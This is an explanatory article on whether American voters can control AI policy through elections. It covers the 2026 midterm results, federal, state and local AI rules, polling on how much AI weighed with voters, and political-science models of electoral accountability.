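# Elections and AI policy: whether voters can control it in time

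## Elections and who decides AI policy

Citizens of a democracy rarely decide policy on artificial intelligence (AI) themselves. They elect people who do, and can keep or replace them at the next election. AI policy includes laws on how companies develop and sell AI systems, presidential orders to federal agencies, export licenses for computer chips, and building permits for data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs. In the United States, Congress, the president, federal agencies, fifty states, and thousands of counties and cities share the power to make these decisions, and no single election covers all of them.

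On November 3, 2026, American voters gave the Democratic Party control of both houses of Congress. Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. AI became a prominent issue during the campaign, and the result raised hopes that voters could bring the technology under public control, but also doubts that they could do so in time.

### From opinion to enforcement

Electoral accountability is voters' power to influence officeholders by keeping or removing them at elections. It can change AI policy only if several things happen. Citizens have to form an opinion about AI, and enough of them have to give it weight when they vote, despite competing concerns such as prices and health care. Their votes then have to change who holds office or persuade current officeholders to change course. Officeholders have to make a decision, such as passing a statute or refusing a permit, and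 someone has to enforce it against companies that may prefer to ignore it. Success at one step does not make up for failure at another, so even near-unanimous public opinion will not change policy if officeholders don't act on it.

Colorado's elected legislators passed an AI law that companies never had to comply with in its original form. The 2024 act addressed algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment of people by automated systems), but the legislature later delayed its start until June 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both went to court over the act. On May 14, 2026, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removes "many important safety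 and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The policy lag is the time between an election and the date a resulting rule first binds anyone. For a federal statute that follows from the 2026 vote, the lag will be at least about 61 days, because the new Congress does not sit until January 3, 2027. Drafting, hearings and votes come after that. Laws then usually take effect some time after they are signed. In Colorado, that interval was meant to be about two years.

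### Which government decides what

Congress can write rules that bind AI companies in every state, but so far it has mostly declined to. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that no federal law gave any agency broad authority over AI and that recent Congresses had passed mainly narrow provisions. In December 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal statute. The leading House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

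Congress can also influence AI policy through investigations, which don't need the president's signature. Committee chairs can subpoena documents and compel testimony without the minority party's consent. FOX 5 DC's *What does it actually mean to flip Congress?* (2026) describes this power as the most immediate thing to change hands when control of Congress flips. Investigations can bring facts to light and embarrass a company or an agency, but they cannot by themselves force a company to build its models differently. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked, but not yet required, five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

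The president can act much faster, mainly through executive orders, which are instructions to the federal government. An order cannot create new duties for private companies unless existing law authorizes it, and the next president can quickly cancel it. Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In his own order of June 2, 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this could leave gaps if major developers don't take part.

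The White House's accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic is also voluntary. In early December 2026, the six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges are not legally binding, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

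Where Congress has already delegated power, federal agencies can compel companies as well as ask for their cooperation. The Commerce Department, for example, decides which advanced chips American firms may sell abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, and that in November it issued a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. The administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, which the Congressional Research Service cites as a contrast to the voluntary approach. None of these actions needed a new vote in Congress, so a good deal of AI policy depends on the presidency, which was not on the ballot in 2026.

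States have regulated much of what Congress has not. In 2025, 38 states adopted AI laws, according to *Examining the landscape and limitations of the federal push* (2026), a survey by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, counted 1,134 state bills and 131 enactments that year. The subjects range from transparency about large models to the use of chatbots in mental health care. Companies that sell nationwide often have to plan around the strictest large state, so a law from California or New York can affect people who can't vote there.

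Whether states keep this role depends on preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from a budget bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection but argues that pressure to centralize authority has persisted. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

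Groups that otherwise disagree about regulation largely agree on the limits of a president's power over state laws. The pro-business Washington Legal Foundation (2026) holds that only Congress has the authority for broad preemption, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center likewise denies that a president can eliminate state laws. What states can do therefore depends largely on the wording of any federal statute. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. Trahan's November 2026 rewrite would make the federal rule a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place.

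Local governments control land use, including where data centers can be built. Even the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which urges Congress to override many state AI laws, would leave zoning for AI infrastructure to the states, and states leave most zoning to counties and cities. Voters can sometimes decide these questions directly through ballot measures. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local measures on data centers in 2026, of which 40 went against the industry. These votes are the most direct way for voters to influence AI policy, but their effect is local. A county that refuses a data center still can't control a model that a company trains in another state.

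### Veto points and campaign money

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a proposal from becoming law. A federal AI bill must get past many of them. A committee chair can deny it a hearing, and the speaker of the House, through the Rules Committee, can keep it off the floor. In the Senate, the filibuster means that most bills need 60 of 100 votes to advance. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers.

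Veto points make existing law hard to change. The United States has no broad federal AI statute, which suits companies that want few rules, but it has a growing body of state law, which many of the same companies want Congress to override. Divided government makes it harder both to pass a federal statute and to override state laws. National Law Review therefore expects many federal safety proposals to stall and thinks Congress is far less likely to preempt state laws than it was before the election.

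Money enters the process earlier, while voters are still deciding. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by November 6, according to Gage. Critics of the AI industry accounted for more than half of that spending.

### The electoral calendar and the 2026 result

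The federal offices that matter for AI policy come up for election on different cycles:

| Office | Term | Next general election | Winners take office |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives (all 435 seats) | 2 years | November 7, 2028 | January 3, 2029 |
| Senate (about a third of 100 seats) | 6 years | November 7, 2028 | January 3, 2029 |
| President | 4 years | November 7, 2028 | January 20, 2029 |

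Most states hold their main elections in even-numbered years, but some do not. Louisiana, for example, elects a governor in 2027 (WWNO, *Dec. 12 election predictions; end of Hurricane season*, 2026).

The framers of the Constitution deliberately staggered Senate terms, so a single election can replace the whole House but only part of the Senate. Roughly two-thirds of the senators who will vote on AI bills in 2027 did not face voters in 2026, and those who won six-year terms that November will serve until January 2033. The Constitution also bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so voters can no longer reward or punish Trump himself, only his party.

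Democrats won a House majority of 260 to 173, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. Two Louisiana seats will be decided in runoffs on December 12. Tallies from before December 3 give the Democrats 259 because a Minnesota recount was still under way. In the Senate, they will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, up from 47 before the election. The 56 include two independents who sit with the party, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*. The cost of living and corruption were the main campaign issues, and AI mattered considerably less.

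The 120th Congress convenes at noon on January 3, 2027, unless Congress has set another date by law. Democrats will then decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers, but they will be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need, and Trump has threatened to veto their agenda. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans and will hold 30, their first majority since 2011. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

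### The question in dispute

People who follow AI policy closely disagree about what voters can expect. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) argued that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that the results would determine what happens to AI and that strong legislation had become much more likely. Lau and colleagues go further and see an apparent mandate to address AI, though they concede that its shape is unclear. On this view, voters are influencing AI policy, if slowly, and the next test comes in 2028. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) write in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that voters will then judge whether politicians managed to do anything.

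Some people who doubt that voters can control AI policy in time point to money, including campaign spending and lobbying between elections. More than 640 companies lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, well over twice as many as in 2023. Others point to delay. NHPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) warned that voters hoping for swift change could be disappointed, since bills that Trump vetoes may serve mainly as campaign material for 2028.

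A third group worries about how fast the technology is changing. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said at a debate in December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia was objecting to a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for three years, but his point applies equally to a Congress that takes three years to pass a law. The research group METR estimated in November that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled within a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own research.

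These worries call for different remedies. A president and a Congress who agree with each other could end the delay in 2029, which would be enough if delay were the only problem. But if the problem is how fast AI is developing, a law passed in 2029 might be exactly what voters asked for in 2026 and still come after companies had made the most important choices.

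## How concern about AI becomes a reason to vote

A voter can hold a firm opinion about AI and still ignore it when choosing a candidate. Salience is the weight an issue carries in that choice. Most Americans say AI is developing "too fast". The share was 64% in an October 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In March, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people a similar question and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, 26% thought the pace was right and 2% thought it too slow. Not everyone who thought AI was moving too fast was pessimistic about its future development, since 41% of respondents were pessimistic and 44% were optimistic. Far fewer people vote based on these opinions than hold them.

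### One vote, many issues

Issue bundling means that one vote must express a view on many issues at once. A voter might give the economy a weight of 0.6, health care 0.3 and AI 0.1. Suppose this voter scores candidate A 8 points above candidate B on AI, B 2 points above A on the economy, and the two equally on health care. B's weighted advantage is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and A's is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the voter chooses B despite much preferring A's AI policy.

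If the weight on AI rises to 0.2 and the others shrink in proportion, to about 0.53 for the economy and 0.27 for health care, A's advantage doubles to 1.6 and B's falls to about 1.07. A now wins, although the voter's opinion of both candidates hasn't changed. With these scores, the vote switches from B to A once AI's weight passes one seventh, or about 0.14. If A led by only 4 points on AI, the weight would have to pass 0.25. If both candidates had the same AI policy, no increase in AI's weight could make it the deciding issue.

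The winner also learns little from a vote that bundles many issues. When AI's weight is 0.1, B can take the victory as approval of an AI policy that this voter disliked. Many Republicans faced a similar choice in November 2026. Most of them opposed a new data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Where local ballot measures let voters decide on data centers alone, they nearly always chose restrictions.

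### How much AI weighed in 2026

Estimates of how many voters considered AI important in the 2026 campaign range from under 0.5% to 56%, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. AP-NORC asked registered voters what the next Congress should treat as a high priority (National Herald, *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*). *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two October polls that asked for a single issue. Reuters and Ipsos asked for the most important problem facing the country, while the New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue as the most important for their vote. Exit pollsters asked 79,668 voters how much each of several issues had mattered (Townhall, *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning*, 2026).

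| Pollster and question | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena: most important issue for your vote (free choice) | under 0.5% | economy, 22% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: most important problem facing the US | 3% | education ranked lower |
| AP-NORC: new AI laws as a high priority for Congress | about 40% | lower living costs, about 80% |
| Exit poll: AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor | 56% | government corruption, 90% |

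These results are compatible because voters who can name only one issue will often name the economy, but they can call every issue important when they rate each one separately. For example, UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports on a pre-election telephone survey in which Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters about 11 topics between October 1 and 19. Half of them called the economy extremely important, and half said the same of health care. Climate change came last, but 29% still called it extremely important.

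Rankings can also mislead because an issue can outrank several famous ones and still be the main concern of very few people. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports, based on Blue Rose polling, that AI had become a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. That is possible even if fewer than 0.5% of people name AI as their main concern. The New York Times and Siena found a similar order in battleground states, where AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism although less than 1% of voters named it. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

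The share of people who named AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21% in surveys by Navigator, a progressive polling project. Political professionals largely hadn't expected this. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% named inflation. By October, technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic campaign advertising, just ahead of crime. In almost half of the key battleground races for the House, the party's campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in the public notes it uses to suggest messages to outside groups. Campaigns can misjudge voters, but the advertising suggests they thought voters cared about AI.

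Polls that let voters name only one top issue may also understate how much AI matters to them. Hashim and colleagues argue that AI feeds into broader worries about corruption, job losses and electricity bills. A voter who blames a data center for a higher power bill may well name "the cost of living" as their top issue.

### Reading the exit poll

The exit poll's 56% errs in the other direction, by overstating AI's effect on votes. In the results that Townhall published, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the Iran war, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centers, the lowest of the five issues. The percentages add up to 382, so the average voter called nearly four of the five crucial or major. When voters rate most issues this highly, the ratings can't separate the issues that changed votes from those that were merely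 on people's minds.

Of the 56%, 23 points came from voters who called data centers "crucial" to their congressional vote and 33 from those who called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The "crucial" share is the more useful figure. By comparison, majorities of young voters, Latinos and women said the cost of living was crucial, CBS News (2026) reported in its analysis of how Democrats won.

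Voters can call AI "crucial" even if it didn't change their vote. A lifelong Democrat who hates the data center down the road can truthfully call the issue crucial and still have voted for the Democrat without it. A Republican engineer who wants more data centers can give the same answer, since respondents aren't asked which side they are on. People are also not very good at reporting their own reasons, and some may repeat what their preferred campaign had been talking about.

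Exit-poll figures on whether AI harms society need similar care because they vary somewhat between news outlets. CBS News found that most voters think AI does more harm than good. In 2025, the national television networks and the Associated Press all used the same survey, the Voter Poll by SSRS (2025), and the 2026 coverage seems to have relied on it again. But outlets publish results at different times, and pollsters keep adding interviews and later adjust the sample to match the actual vote. Edwards-Levy (2025) warned in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump* that the earliest numbers lack that adjustment. The list of five issues above is based on 79,668 interviews, while the Associated Press eventually reported on more than 100,000 voters, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). Gaps of a few points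 between outlets are therefore expected and are weak evidence about voters' views.

Bigger gaps between polls usually come from how the question was worded or who answered it. Someone who expects AI to eliminate jobs and also to cure diseases could tell CBS that AI does more harm than good and still tell Blue Rose that they are optimistic. Opposition to a local data center was 76% in the NBC exit poll, 72% in a poll that EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites, and 65% in an August survey of all adults, including those who didn't go on to vote.

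### Did AI decide any votes?

Some Democrats campaigned as if concern about AI would sway voters. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas appealed to unease about data centers and beat Republican incumbents, while Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after making his support for state AI laws central to his campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had once wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". He later announced a halt to new data center permits but still lost to Hinojosa.

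These wins are weaker evidence than they look, because a party that gains ground almost everywhere will have winners with nearly every kind of message. Abbott's defeat is ambiguous too. Voters may have doubted his change of course, as Hinojosa urged them to, or they may have been voting on something else.

The best statistical evidence for an AI effect comes from the August survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed data centers in their communities, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican (The Conversation, 2026). In states with a Senate race, the split was 47% to 28%. But 76% of Democrats opposed data centers, compared with 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats, independents and Republicans, those rates would make 39% of opponents Democrats and 27% Republicans,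 even if the issue changed no one's vote.

The researchers therefore controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics. Among people who were alike in these respects, opponents of data centers still leaned more toward Democratic candidates. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but it doesn't show that data centers changed votes. Many Democratic candidates attacked data centers while Trump defended them, so people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's position. Something the researchers didn't control for could also explain both attitudes. For example, if two independents have the same ideology, age and education, the one hit harder by rising electricity bills may resent both the local data center and the party in power. The survey also measured voting intentions in August, not votes in November. To get closer to an answer,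 researchers would need to follow the same people over time or randomly vary what they hear about data centers.

The national pattern supports Hashim's view that AI decided few votes. Voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and most voters said that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision. Trump's approval was 38% in early exit polls (CBS News, 2026). Young voters swung 35 points toward Democrats, and even rural and small-town voters swung 11. Shifts this broad are easier to explain by prices and an unpopular president than by data centers.

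Democrats could have lost 42 of their 260 House seats and five of their 56 Senate seats and still have controlled both chambers. AI would have had to change the result in at least 43 races to decide control of the House, and nobody has produced evidence of anything close to that.

Concern about AI may well have tipped a few elections. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by two points, which is enough to decide a close race. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of political committees that favors stricter AI rules, told followers that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small fraction of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have never been top-five issues for most voters but have enough single-issue voters to swing elections. The comparison is fair, but it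 is unclear whether AI has that kind of base, since opposing a nearby data center is easier than caring about AI policy year after year.

### When politicians raise the issue

If salience is low, politicians who want AI rules might simply talk about AI more. An experiment suggests that this can backfire. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, with an analysis plan that they had registered in advance. They randomly assigned each person either to a control group or to read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician:

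- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement described the future as uncertain and promised both promotion and protection.

The researchers then asked everyone whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. There was considerable untapped demand for political action in the control group, where 64% wanted politicians to act and 45% were willing to sign a petition, although only 24% could correctly say how large language models work.

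As expected, the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the pessimistic statement were also 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses as a reason to act. But reading a statement that was not pessimistic made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition. The statements influenced people more if they had started with the opposite view, which brought the two sides closer together. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, had been slow to take up AI. They also cite research by Borwein and colleagues, who found that job losses from AI and automation do not drive voters toward candidates who promise to protect workers the way job losses from offshoring do.

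The experiment's results apply only partly to 2026. The drop of about 3 points was for the optimistic and balanced statements, whereas the Democrats who campaigned on AI in 2026 mostly attacked the industry and its data centers. The fictitious politician also had no party and no opponent. Signing a petition differs from voting, and although almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one, only around 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one. The experiment is better evidence that a balanced message about AI does little to motivate people than that every campaign about AI will fail.

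### Votes that AI moves without being an issue

AI can also affect elections through the local economy, even if no voter is thinking about AI policy. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) studied how US counties voted for president in 2020 and 2024. It used millions of job postings to measure labor market tightness (vacancies per unemployed person) and calculated how much of it came from AI jobs.

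Counties with many AI jobs differ from other counties in many other ways, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers used a shift-share design to address this. The "shift" is a nationwide shock, here the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The "share" is the local mix of occupations, which made some counties more exposed to that shock than others. If the more exposed counties then vote differently, and other differences don't explain it, AI adoption is a plausible cause. The researchers also adjusted for industrial robots, import competition and Covid-19, and used the 2016 and 2020 elections as a placebo test because few businesses had adopted AI by then.

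Antoniades and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in labor-market tightness due to AI raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 in Democratic strongholds. These gains are relative to less exposed counties, and Democrats still lost the 2024 election. The researchers identify two mechanisms: moderate voters rewarded the president's party for a stronger local economy, and AI jobs attracted highly educated workers, who tend to vote Democratic.

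The study does not show that AI helps Democrats in general. The president in 2024 was a Democrat, so voters who rewarded the incumbent for growth were rewarding Democrats. In 2026 the same habit would have favored Republicans, while an inflow of educated workers would still have favored Democrats. The study also covers only presidential elections and an early period in which AI was adding jobs where firms adopted it. Layoffs could reverse the effect. The finding is somewhat discouraging for electoral accountability. The researchers checked Google searches and found that knowledge about AI was unlikely to explain the result. Officeholders who win votes this way have a reason to attract AI investment but learn nothing about what rules voters want.

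### Would more salience produce better policy?

*Seductive Salience*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that good policy probably won't follow once voters care enough about AI, though many advocates of regulation assume it will. Leicht expects voters to notice that AI is important long before they can tell what it is doing. Its benefits, such as productivity growth, are spread out and hard to credit to AI, whereas a local round of layoffs makes a vivid story. Some of the gravest risks, including misuse in cyberattacks or biology, may come with little visible warning. Once AI is a prominent issue, people will blame it for unemployment that has other causes.

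In this account, politicians then make matters worse by fitting AI into arguments they were already having. Critics of corporations treat it as an issue of corporate power, and opponents of big technology firms attack AI labs. A bill's chances of passing come to depend more on how the public feels about the economy than on the risks of AI or the quality of the bill. Leicht's main example is a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two prominent left-wing members of Congress, which he considers so incoherent that even would-be supporters defend it mainly as a way to "send a message".

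Leicht favors public pressure on some issues. Redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, for example, will never pass without it. Pressure is also good at stopping policies. In 2025, very different groups united against the moratorium on state AI laws, but they have found it much harder to agree on what Congress should do instead. For rules that need precision, such as safety requirements for frontier AI or international treaties, Leicht would rather have experts, companies and legislators settle on a compromise before the subject becomes a campaign issue.

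The 2026 evidence partly supports him. In an August survey reported in The Conversation, people who opposed data centers were asked why. 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A legislator who acted on these concerns would regulate water, noise and electricity prices, which would be reasonable but would not make frontier models safer.

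Leicht discusses two serious objections to the plan. The first is that it deliberately delays the public's say. Leicht admits that this worries him, but thinks elected representatives deserve a chance to work out a solution, which voters can then judge at the next presidential election at the earliest. But that judgement would be weak, because voters in 2028 will also be judging everything else the government has done, and an issue that insiders have kept out of the campaign will carry little weight. If voters did reject the compromise, veto points would make it hard to repeal.

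The other objection is that AI companies have no reason to compromise while the public isn't watching, because they benefit from the absence of rules and can spend heavily to preserve it. Leicht calls this a rational reaction for advocates of regulation. He responds largely by warning the companies that if they refuse a moderate deal now, they will face angrier voters and worse laws later. He adds that supporters of regulation now have money and allies in Washington, unlike the small groups that once took on the tobacco industry.

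But the quiet negotiations Leicht favors also depend on voters caring about AI. A warning about angry voters works only if companies believe that such voters exist, and in April 2026 hardly any senior congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' main concerns. The November results made the warning more believable, even though AI decided few races. The negotiations may therefore depend on the high-profile campaigns that Leicht would like advocates to avoid.

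## How votes change what politicians do

Politicians may change course on AI if they fear losing an election, and may ignore even a clear majority if they don't. Voters can reward or punish officeholders for what they have done, which economists and political scientists call sanctioning, or choose candidates who already want the same policy as they do, which is called selection. Sanctioning works only if voters can find out what an officeholder did about AI and still care about it on election day. Selection requires voters to predict what a candidate will do, possibly about AI systems that don't exist yet.

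### Sanctioning and selection

In older theories of elections, citizens compare the candidates' promises and vote for the ones they prefer. Robert Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973) and Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) instead examine how voters can control politicians once they hold office. In Ferejohn's model, voters see results but not effort, and results also depend on luck. Voters can reward good work only with another term, so they set a standard and re-elect any incumbent who meets it. The incumbent knows how hard the job is under current conditions and decides whether another term is worth the effort needed to meet that standard.

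Voters can set the standard for re-election too high. *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (Acemoglu, 2017) presents a model in which the incumbent provides an amount *g* of a public good at a cost of *θ* per unit. The incumbent meets the standard only if *θ* × *g* is no more than *δV*, the discounted value of staying in office. Suppose *δV* is 12. If voters demand 4 units, the incumbent delivers when a unit costs 3 or less. If they demand 6, the incumbent delivers only when a unit costs 2 or less. A tougher standard gives voters more when politicians meet it, but politicians meet it less often. By this logic, voters who insist that Congress bring AI fully under control within two years might get less than voters who insist on one specific law.

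Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, argues that elections make more sense as a way to select good politicians than to punish bad performance. One problem with punishment is that voters look ahead. If a senator blocks an AI bill that most voters wanted, but the challenger seems worse on nearly everything else, voters who care about the next six years will re-elect the senator. The senator can foresee this and has little fear of losing office over the bill. Another problem is that voters often can't observe what politicians do or tell whether it serves the public. This is a serious obstacle for AI policy, since few people could say whether a testing requirement for frontier models is strict or empty.

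A legislator who shares the voters' aims needs less watching, which is useful when decisions are technical and hard to foresee. But candidates who don't share those aims have a strong incentive to pretend they do.

### When defying voters pays

A simple condition shows what sanctioning depends on. An incumbent has a reason to follow voters if:

discount factor × fall in re-election chance from defying them × value of office > private gain from defying them

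The discount factor is the value the incumbent places on a future benefit relative to the same benefit today. The private gain can be a donor's goodwill, a future job, or the satisfaction of enacting a policy the incumbent thinks is right. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, defiance lowers the chance of re-election by 5 percentage points, and office is worth 100. The left side is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the incumbent will follow voters if the private gain from defiance is 4, but not if it is 5.

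The fall in re-election chance depends on salience. If hardly anyone votes on AI, defiance might lower the chance by only half a percentage point, and the left side drops to 0.45. In a close race with an intense group of AI voters, defiance might lower it by 10 points, which raises the left side to 9. The left side also depends on how far away the next election is. If 0.9 is the discount for a single year, the discount for a senator who has just won a six-year term is 0.9 to the sixth power, and the left side falls from 4.5 to about 2.7. For a House member with a two-year term, it falls to about 4.1.

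Selection changes how much politicians gain by defying voters. Politicians who already want what voters want would lose by defying them, so they follow voters even when their seats are completely safe.

Politicians who can't run again have no chance of re-election to lose, so the left side is zero and any gain makes defiance worthwhile. Trump is now in this position. Such politicians may still care about their party, their reputation or some other office, but voters have lost their most direct means of influencing them. Economic growth is higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs are lower, under US governors who can run again than under otherwise similar governors who can't. Selection also seems to matter, because governors who have won re-election do better on these measures than first-term governors, other things being equal.

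*Political accountability under moral hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2025) analyzes how voters should vary these incentives over a politician's career. In its model, first-term politicians are among the most likely to lose and work the hardest. If Congress resembles the model, the Democrats who took seats from Republicans in November 2026 will probably pay more attention to voters' views on AI than long-serving colleagues in safe seats.

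Anticipation is when a politician changes position before an election to avoid losing votes. It can get voters a different policy without removing anyone, so counting defeated incumbents understates voters' influence. But anticipation depends on what politicians believe about voters, and those beliefs can be wrong. Politicians may also abandon the new position after the election.

### Do voters move politicians or replace them?

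Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, used very close races to test whether members of the US House adjust to voters or vote as they prefer once elected. Districts where a Democrat won with 50.5% of the vote are much like districts where a Democrat lost with 49.5%, so the winner's party is almost a matter of chance. But the winning party then holds the seat and has an advantage at the next election.

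That advantage could make the district's later voting record more liberal in two ways. First, a Democrat is more likely to win the next election, and Democrats vote differently from Republicans. Second, if candidates adjust to voters, a Democrat in a strong position can vote further left, while a weaker one has to move toward the center. Lee and colleagues wanted to know how much of the total effect came from this adjustment.

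The study scored representatives from 0 to 100 using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that picks about 20 important votes in each Congress. The data ran from 1946 to 1995 and included 915 cases in which the Democrat had won between 48% and 52% of the vote. The representative chosen at the next election scored 21.2 points higher where the Democrat had barely won than where the Democrat had barely lost. In these districts, Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans, and a narrow win made the party 48 percentage points more likely to win the next election. Multiplying these two figures gives about 22.8 points, which accounts for the entire 21.2-point difference, so representatives adjusting their positions to voters contributed virtually nothing.

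Lee and colleagues suggest that candidates gain little by promising to moderate, because nothing binds them after the election and so voters discount the promise. *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”* (Button, 2018) repeated their analysis with newer methods and data up to 2012 and got the same result.

Jones and Walsh reached a different conclusion in *How Do Voters Matter?*, which studied the redrawing of congressional districts in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. A larger share of Democrats in a district made a Democratic representative more likely, but it also moved individual representatives to the left. This result may be compatible with the earlier one. A close win changes a party's advantage but not the voters, whereas redistricting gives a politician different voters. Members of Congress might ignore a small change in their chances of winning but notice that they now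 represent different people.

Comparisons between districts can also miss changes that affect the whole country. If concern about AI pushed every member of Congress toward stricter rules by the same amount, the gap between narrowly Democratic and narrowly Republican districts would stay the same. James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson looked for such national changes in *Dynamic Representation* (1995). They combined many survey questions into a measure of how liberal or conservative the public was over several decades, then compared it with decisions by Congress, the president and the Supreme Court. They found that policy followed opinion. House members responded mainly by anticipating the next election, while the Senate changed mainly because voters replaced some senators.

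In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018), Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw found a similar but slow response in US states from 1936 to 2014. States with more liberal publics later adopted more liberal policies, but large shifts came from small changes that accumulated over many years. Changes in the governing party explained only a fraction of the response, so much of it seems to have come from incumbents who adapted to public opinion.

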